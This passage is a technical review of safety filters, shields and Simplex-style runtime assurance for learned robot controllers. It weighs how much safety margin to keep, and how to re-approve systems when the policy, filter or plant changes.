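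On a real robot playing against a person, the method completed its task in 7 of 10 trials in each role. The best alternative completed 5 as attacker and 6 as defender, but ten trials are too few to confirm a difference this small. One robot had no violations in ten trials as defender, but it never stopped the attacker because it avoided contact altogether.

These results show that a robust filter need not make a controller less competitive. We can learn little about reserve from them, because Wu and colleagues did not measure how close the robots came to the edge. They emphasise using the same filter in both phases, but they compared this with training without a filter. That is a much larger mismatch than one metre of braking distance, so the comparison is weak evidence against using a stricter filter in training.

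### Blending the fallback in gradually

In the blended controller that Cao and colleagues tested, the fallback's share of the command is

λ = (e^(k(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^k − 1),

where m is the margin on a scale from 0 at the edge to 1 far inside. The sharpness k determines how late the fallback comes in.

| Scaled margin m | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 8% | below 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 22% | below 0.1% |
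| 0.1 | 85% | 60% | 8% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A low k creates a reserve because the fallback steers the system inwards while there is still room. But Cao and colleagues let the learner adjust k between 1 and 25 to raise its return. In their cart-pole task, the fallback drives the cart to one position and the reward favours another. The further apart these positions were, the higher k became, and the less weight the fallback received at the same margin. The reserve therefore shrinks where the reward conflicts most with keeping it. A designer can preserve the reserve by fixing k or lowering its upper limit.

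Blending made learning easier. When the two cart positions were 0.1 or 0.2 metres apart, a learner behind a hard switch stopped reducing interventions after about 20,000 steps, and its value estimates got worse. With blending, the fallback's share kept falling, and it also fell over three training runs on a physical cart-pole. The decline doesn't prove that the controllers kept more margin, because a rising k also lowers the share.

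### Risk thresholds in shields

In a system with random outcomes, a shield can enforce a reserve by limiting the risk it tolerates. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a shield that blocks every action whose lowest achievable risk of a later violation exceeds a threshold δ, as the shield in the Snake experiment does. If every action's risk exceeds δ, the shield permits only the least risky actions.

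In their example, an agent crosses a grid of slippery tiles beside lava. It slips north or south, depending on the tile's tilt, with probability 0.1. The threshold δ sets the minimum distance that the agent keeps from the lava. In a simplified version where only consecutive slips can carry the agent into the lava, the risk is 0.1 when one slip is enough, 0.01 when it takes two and 0.001 when it takes three. The agent must therefore stay at least two slips away with δ = 0.01 and at least three with δ = 0.001, so each tenfold cut in δ adds one tile of distance.

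Pranger and Könighofer trained shielded agents with each of the two thresholds, and an agent without a shield. The shielded agents earned high reward early, with few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

A larger reward for going closer can outweigh a penalty, but not a risk threshold. But the protection a threshold gives depends on the model's probabilities. If the real chance of a slip is 0.2, an agent three slips from the lava runs a risk of 0.008, eight times the threshold. The threshold also applies to each action separately, so an agent that accepts a risk of 0.001 a hundred times can run a total risk of nearly 10%. To limit the risk of a whole mission, the designer has to account for the number of risky steps. When the probabilities of disturbances are unknown, the same software can instead treat the environment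 as an opponent and compute the worst case. Both calculations need a finite model, and the current tool handles only small ones.

### Whether extra reserve is worth its cost

A serious argument against all of these methods is that if the filter's set already withstands every modeled disturbance, a controller at the edge of that set is as safe in the model as one far inside, and extra reserve only lowers the return. An engineer who doubts the model should widen its disturbance bounds, because the filter then enforces the change and everyone can see it, whereas caution that comes only from training is harder to inspect and easier to lose.

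Known faults should be handled in the filter, as the argument holds. The argument also justifies adding no further reserve when designers have measured the bounds in the states where the controller operates, computed the safe set soundly, and confirmed it with recovery tests from the handover states.

It fails when the set is only an approximation. The robots of Wu and colleagues caused violations in 10 to 12% of simulated games, whereas with a perfect filter they would have caused none. Cao and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they varied the threshold at which the fallback takes full control. A threshold of 0 uses the fallback's whole certified region, while 0.5 shrinks the region to 71% of its width and 0.75 to half. The table gives averages over five runs with blending.

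| Threshold | Cart-pole return | Quadrotor return | Quadrotor violations | Quadruped return | Quadruped violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 478 | 498 | 1.0 | 3,485 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 477 | 564 | 0.2 | 2,550 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 475 | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 469 | 694 | 0 | 1,479 | 0 |

On two tasks, the violations stopped only when the researchers shrank the region, although all of it should have been safe. With a hard switch, the quadrotor averaged 54 violations at a threshold of 0 and none at 0.75. Two likely causes are that the researchers computed the region from a linear model and that their monitor tests only the current state. At a threshold of 0, the monitor therefore reacts when the system is already leaving the region. The paper's main results list no violations for blending on any task, but the quadrotor and quadruped figures match the runs at a threshold of 0.5, even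 though an appendix gives the default as 0.

The reserve's effect on return varied greatly between tasks. On the cart-pole, the return fell by less than 2%, even at a threshold of 0.75. On the quadrotor, it rose by about half at 0.5, perhaps because learning went more smoothly away from the edge. The quadruped lost 42% of its return at the same threshold, although its results varied so much between runs that the size of the loss is uncertain. A designer would therefore need to measure the effect on the task at hand.

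Reserve can also be useful behind a sound filter because it makes takeovers rarer, and every takeover has some chance of failing. A controller that runs exactly at the filter's edge triggers the fallback whenever ordinary noise carries it over. If the cart keeps a metre of reserve, most of that noise doesn't trigger the fallback.

If the cart starts to brake from 10 m/s a metre earlier, each trip takes 0.1 seconds longer. Suppose that once in 100,000 trips a fault exceeds the margin budget, but by little enough for the extra metre to cover. The reserve then prevents one crash for every 10,000 seconds of added trip time, a little under three hours, so it is worth keeping if a crash is worse than that delay.

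## Keeping the margin when the controller or the envelope changes

Margin measurements and recovery tests apply only to the policy, filter and physical system that were tested. Engineers may later retrain the policy or enlarge the set that the filter enforces, and brakes wear even if the software doesn't change. Any of these changes can put the system back at the edge of the envelope, and the number of takeovers may fall as this happens.

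### Retraining in service

The original Simplex design took control away from a learned controller that proposed an unrecoverable action, and someone had to re-enable the controller by hand. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the controller learn from the failure and then resume control.

1. Failover. The switching filter rejects a proposed action and the fallback takes over.
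2. Collection of samples. While the fallback drives, the learned controller keeps proposing actions, which the system simulates for one step but does not execute. It stores each proposal, with some random noise added, together with the simulated result and a reward. The reward is a large penalty if the proposal would have triggered the filter, and the ordinary task reward otherwise.
3. Retraining. At every step with the fallback in charge, an off-policy algorithm called DDPG updates the policy. It draws on the new samples and on those left from the original training.
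4. Return of control. The learned controller resumes once the system is far enough from the switching boundary, or once a simulation shows that it would not trigger the filter again for a set number of steps.

The samples never contain the fallback's actions, and a pendulum experiment shows why. Policies trained on the fallback's actions instead of their own blocked actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while policies penalised for their blocked actions never did.

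The main test used a simulated rover that has to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. When the rover is at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes control 0.41 metres from an obstacle and returns it only at 0.81 metres, which prevents rapid switching. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 updates. The researchers then tested four versions of the policy, without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting positions.

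| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million extra samples of the original training, probably because retraining concentrates on situations the rover actually encounters.

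The second system was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. Its fallback can only switch off the pump, because no command can undo an excessive dose. The researchers deliberately cut the initial training short. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In 1,000 test runs, the initial policy always reached an unrecoverable state and the retrained policy never did, although the initial policy was so weak that it left plenty of room for improvement.

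### Avoiding takeovers or keeping distance

Like any penalty on interventions, the one used in this retraining can eliminate takeovers without making the controller keep extra margin. The rover lost 20,000 for proposing an action that would trigger the filter, gained 10,000 for reaching the target, and at every other step lost an amount that grew with its distance from the target. Outside the takeover distance, the reward did not depend on how close the rover was to an obstacle, so the rover could pass just beyond that distance with no extra penalty. A neural network can't exactly reproduce the sudden drop in reward at the takeover distance, so the trained rover may have stayed a little further away, but Phan and colleagues did not report distances.

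The pancreas task is different because its reward is highest near a glucose level of 7.8 mmol/L, well inside the safe range of 4 to 11, so a retrained controller learns to stay away from the limits.

If the task does not reward keeping away from the edge of the safety envelope, the designer can add a reward that does. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) measure the state with a function V that is 0 at the centre of the envelope and 1 at its edge. The reward they add falls as the next state's V rises, so moving inwards increases it even when no takeover is near. A strong enough performance reward could still outweigh this added reward.

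Their filter also intervenes early. On a real four-legged robot, the fallback took over at V = 0.65, which is about 81% of the way from the centre to the edge because V grows with the square of the distance from the centre. The fallback then kept control for ten steps to bring the robot further inside.

Unlike Phan and colleagues, they store the fallback's action instead of the learner's. They report that after 20 runs of 15 seconds, the robot behaved safely with the fallback switched off. The reward for moving inwards may explain this, but their learner had also trained in simulation and only added corrections to a model-based controller. A single demonstration is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

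### Enlarging the envelope

Old switching rules can leave a learned controller unused much of the time. In a cruise-control task, Miller and colleagues found that a rule based on reachability analysis let the untrusted controller drive only 12 to 19% of the time. A switching rule trained by reinforcement learning raised this to between 54 and 72%, and also lengthened the minimum time to collision in all three variations.

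A fixed distance threshold is wasteful because a drone flying parallel to the edge of its permitted airspace may be safe at a distance where a drone flying towards the edge can no longer turn back. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a switch that also uses speed and wind. Their simulated six-rotor drone had to stay inside a box-shaped corridor, and without protection it left the corridor on about a quarter of flights. The fallback stopped the rotors and opened a parachute, which ended the mission. The learned switch consistently gave a better trade-off than a distance threshold between keeping the drone inside the corridor and avoiding parachute deployments.

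The designer sets this trade-off through the reward, which subtracts 1 for leaving the corridor and α for deploying the parachute. If the parachute reliably keeps the drone inside, the best rule with α = 0.1 is to deploy it only when the chance of leaving is at least about 10%. With a higher α, the drone completes more missions but runs a greater risk of leaving the corridor.

Miller and colleagues rule out such a trade by setting the penalty for a violation at

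r / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where r is the largest reward per step and n is the number of states. No reward collected before or after a violation can then make up for it, so the best switching rule is safe whenever a safe one exists. In practice they replace n with the maximum number of steps. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500 for a reward of 1 per step. Their trained switches had no failures in 100 random scenarios per task, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

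This penalty applies only to violations, so the best rule need not keep a margin. It may even let the system leave the set of states from which the fallback can recover. In the paper's three-state example, the best rule always leaves the untrusted controller in charge, even though the system visits a state from which the fallback could not keep it safe. If engineers later retrain the controller and the new version makes a mistake in that state, the fallback cannot prevent a violation.

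A filter built on the recoverable set protects against any learned controller, but a switching rule optimised for one controller needs new approval whenever that controller changes. The designer can at least include distance in the switch's reward, since the theorem allows any non-negative reward.

### Proofs that follow the controller

Maderbacher and colleagues' method keeps a proof for every state it adds to the recoverable set, but it can also remove margin. In their example, a variable x must stay between −3 and 8, and the learned controller tries to keep it as high as possible. The initial analysis covers only the range from −1 to 2. When the controller tries to reach 4, a new proof succeeds and the filter extends the range.

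At x = 6, the existing fallback would overshoot the limit, so the software searches for a short sequence of commands that brings x back, adds that sequence to the fallback, and extends the range again. After one more repair, the range reaches the safety limit of 8, and the gap between the highest permitted value and the limit has shrunk from 6 to zero.

The same thing happened in a simulation of two connected water tanks. When a controller kept adding water, the tanks ended up nearly full and the system switched rapidly between the two controllers. On a simulated racetrack, a controller following an optimised racing line needed more extensions than one that stayed near the middle of the road.

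These extensions are safe if each proof includes the disturbances, delays and sensor errors in the margin budget. Suppose a coarse analysis triggers the cart's fallback 17 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. A better proof that includes the budget reduces this to 12.31 metres, removing only distance that was not needed. A proof on the nominal model reduces it to 10 metres, which also removes the 2.31 metres that cover the disturbances, delays and sensor errors.

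The danger is greatest when engineers optimise both the filter and the learned controller. In the table, the cautious controller starts braking at 20 metres when travelling at 10 m/s, and the fast one brakes as late as the filter allows.

| Learned controller | Filter takes over at (m) | Braking starts at (m) | Distance beyond the 12.31 m needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 17 | 20 | 7.7 |
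| Cautious | 10 | 20 | 7.7 |
| Fast | 17 | 17 | 4.7 |
| Fast | 10 | 10 | −2.3 |

Either change alone leaves enough distance, but with both, the cart hits the wall if all three faults occur. Engineers would miss this if they tested the new filter only with the old controller and the new controller only with the old filter. Miller, Maderbacher, Lazarus and their colleagues each adapted the switching rule to a fixed controller, so their experiments couldn't measure how quickly the margin disappears when both adapt.

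### Changes in the plant

Wear, load and weather can shrink the true recoverable set while the filter continues to enforce the old one. Suppose a load makes the cart 25% heavier. The same braking force now decelerates it at only 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If the fallback takes over 12.31 metres from the wall, the cart hits the wall at 1.2 m/s even with no delay or sensor error. With both delay and sensor error, it hits at 3.3 m/s.

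The log may show no change in margin before the crash, because the monitor still calculates margin with the old braking figure. Engineers need to compare the measured response to each command with the model's prediction. Every hard stop provides such a measurement, but a controller that brakes gently and rarely triggers the fallback makes few hard stops, so engineers should schedule full-braking tests well away from the wall.

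Retraining may not correct for such changes either. The Neural Simplex Architecture simulates the result of each stored proposal, so the retraining samples will be outdated if the plant model is. Phan and colleagues left differences between the model and the real plant to future work.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) addresses these differences by updating the fallback while the system runs. The learned controller may operate only within a fixed fraction of each safety limit, which leaves a margin for computation, communication and actuator delays. When the system reaches this margin, the fallback updates its linear model from the latest sensor readings and calculates a new control law to steer the system back inside the permitted region. The safety proof assumes a bound on the remaining model error. A separate mechanism estimates that error and adjusts the command if it exceeds the bound.

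Mao and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot on uneven ground with unexpected ice. The robot fell with a conventional runtime-assurance design and hit an obstacle with a neural Simplex design, in both cases after reaching two of the four waypoints. With the updated fallback, it reached all four in 45 seconds, compared with 56 seconds when the fallback controlled it alone. Mao and colleagues argue that the conventional designs depend on a fallback whose safety no longer holds when the model is badly wrong. They report only one result per design, so the results support this argument but don't establish a failure rate.

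Updating the fallback's model can't restore lost braking force. If ice doubles the stopping distance, the fallback also has to take over earlier, but the takeover boundary in this design is a fixed fraction of the safety limits. Mao and colleagues suggest adding reachability analysis to give earlier warning.

### A re-approval procedure

In every log, engineers should record the versions of the policy, filter and fallback, the margin, the proposed and executed actions, and the plant's measured response. If the filter can extend its own safe set, they should also log each extension, because a sudden rise in extensions means the controller is visiting new states. They should compare the logs with the figures recorded at approval. For aircraft, they should also check the procedure against ASTM F3269, an industry standard practice for runtime assurance, and the regulator's requirements.

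Four changes should stop operation:

1. A measured property of the plant approaches the limit in the margin budget. The cart's budget assumes braking of at least 4.5 m/s². If brakes can lose 0.05 m/s² between tests and each test can be wrong by 0.05, the cart should stop running at 4.6.
2. A takeover ends in a violation or uses more distance than the budget allows. If the cart needs more than 12.31 metres to stop from 10 m/s, at least one assumed bound is wrong.
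3. Takeovers become more frequent than the safety claim allows. If the claim assumes one per 1,000 hours, two in the first 100 hours would have a probability of only about 0.5%.
4. The margin falls below its baseline by more than an agreed amount. This applies even if takeovers have become rarer.

If the third or fourth change follows a new policy, engineers can return to the previous policy while they investigate, but this won't help if the plant has changed. Which tests to repeat depends on what changed.

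| Change | What engineers can no longer rely on | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | Old margins, handover states and results with the filter off; any switching rule optimised for the old policy | Margin log, run with the filter off, recovery tests from the new handover states |
| New filter or larger envelope | Old proof and takeover distances | Proof with the full margin budget, recovery tests along the new edge, margin log with the current policy and again after further training |
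| New or repaired fallback | Old recoverable set | Calculation of the set, then all recovery tests |
| Changed plant | Old disturbance bounds and training simulator | Measurement of the bounds, calculation of the set, recovery tests, and a margin log before any retraining |

A policy that updates at every step of a takeover doesn't stay the same long enough for these tests. The rover's policy went through about 71,000 updates, and nobody can approve that many versions. One solution is to collect samples in service but release each retrained policy only after testing. Engineers need to run the new policy in a simulator where its own actions take effect. Letting it make proposals while the old policy drives is not enough, because the old policy determines which states the system visits.

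Engineers can instead let the policy change freely and rely on the filter for safety. The filter must then enforce the whole margin budget, and the recovery tests must cover the entire edge of the enforced set, including states the current policy never visits. Engineers must also calculate the claimed failure rate using the highest takeover rate they would tolerate before stopping the system.
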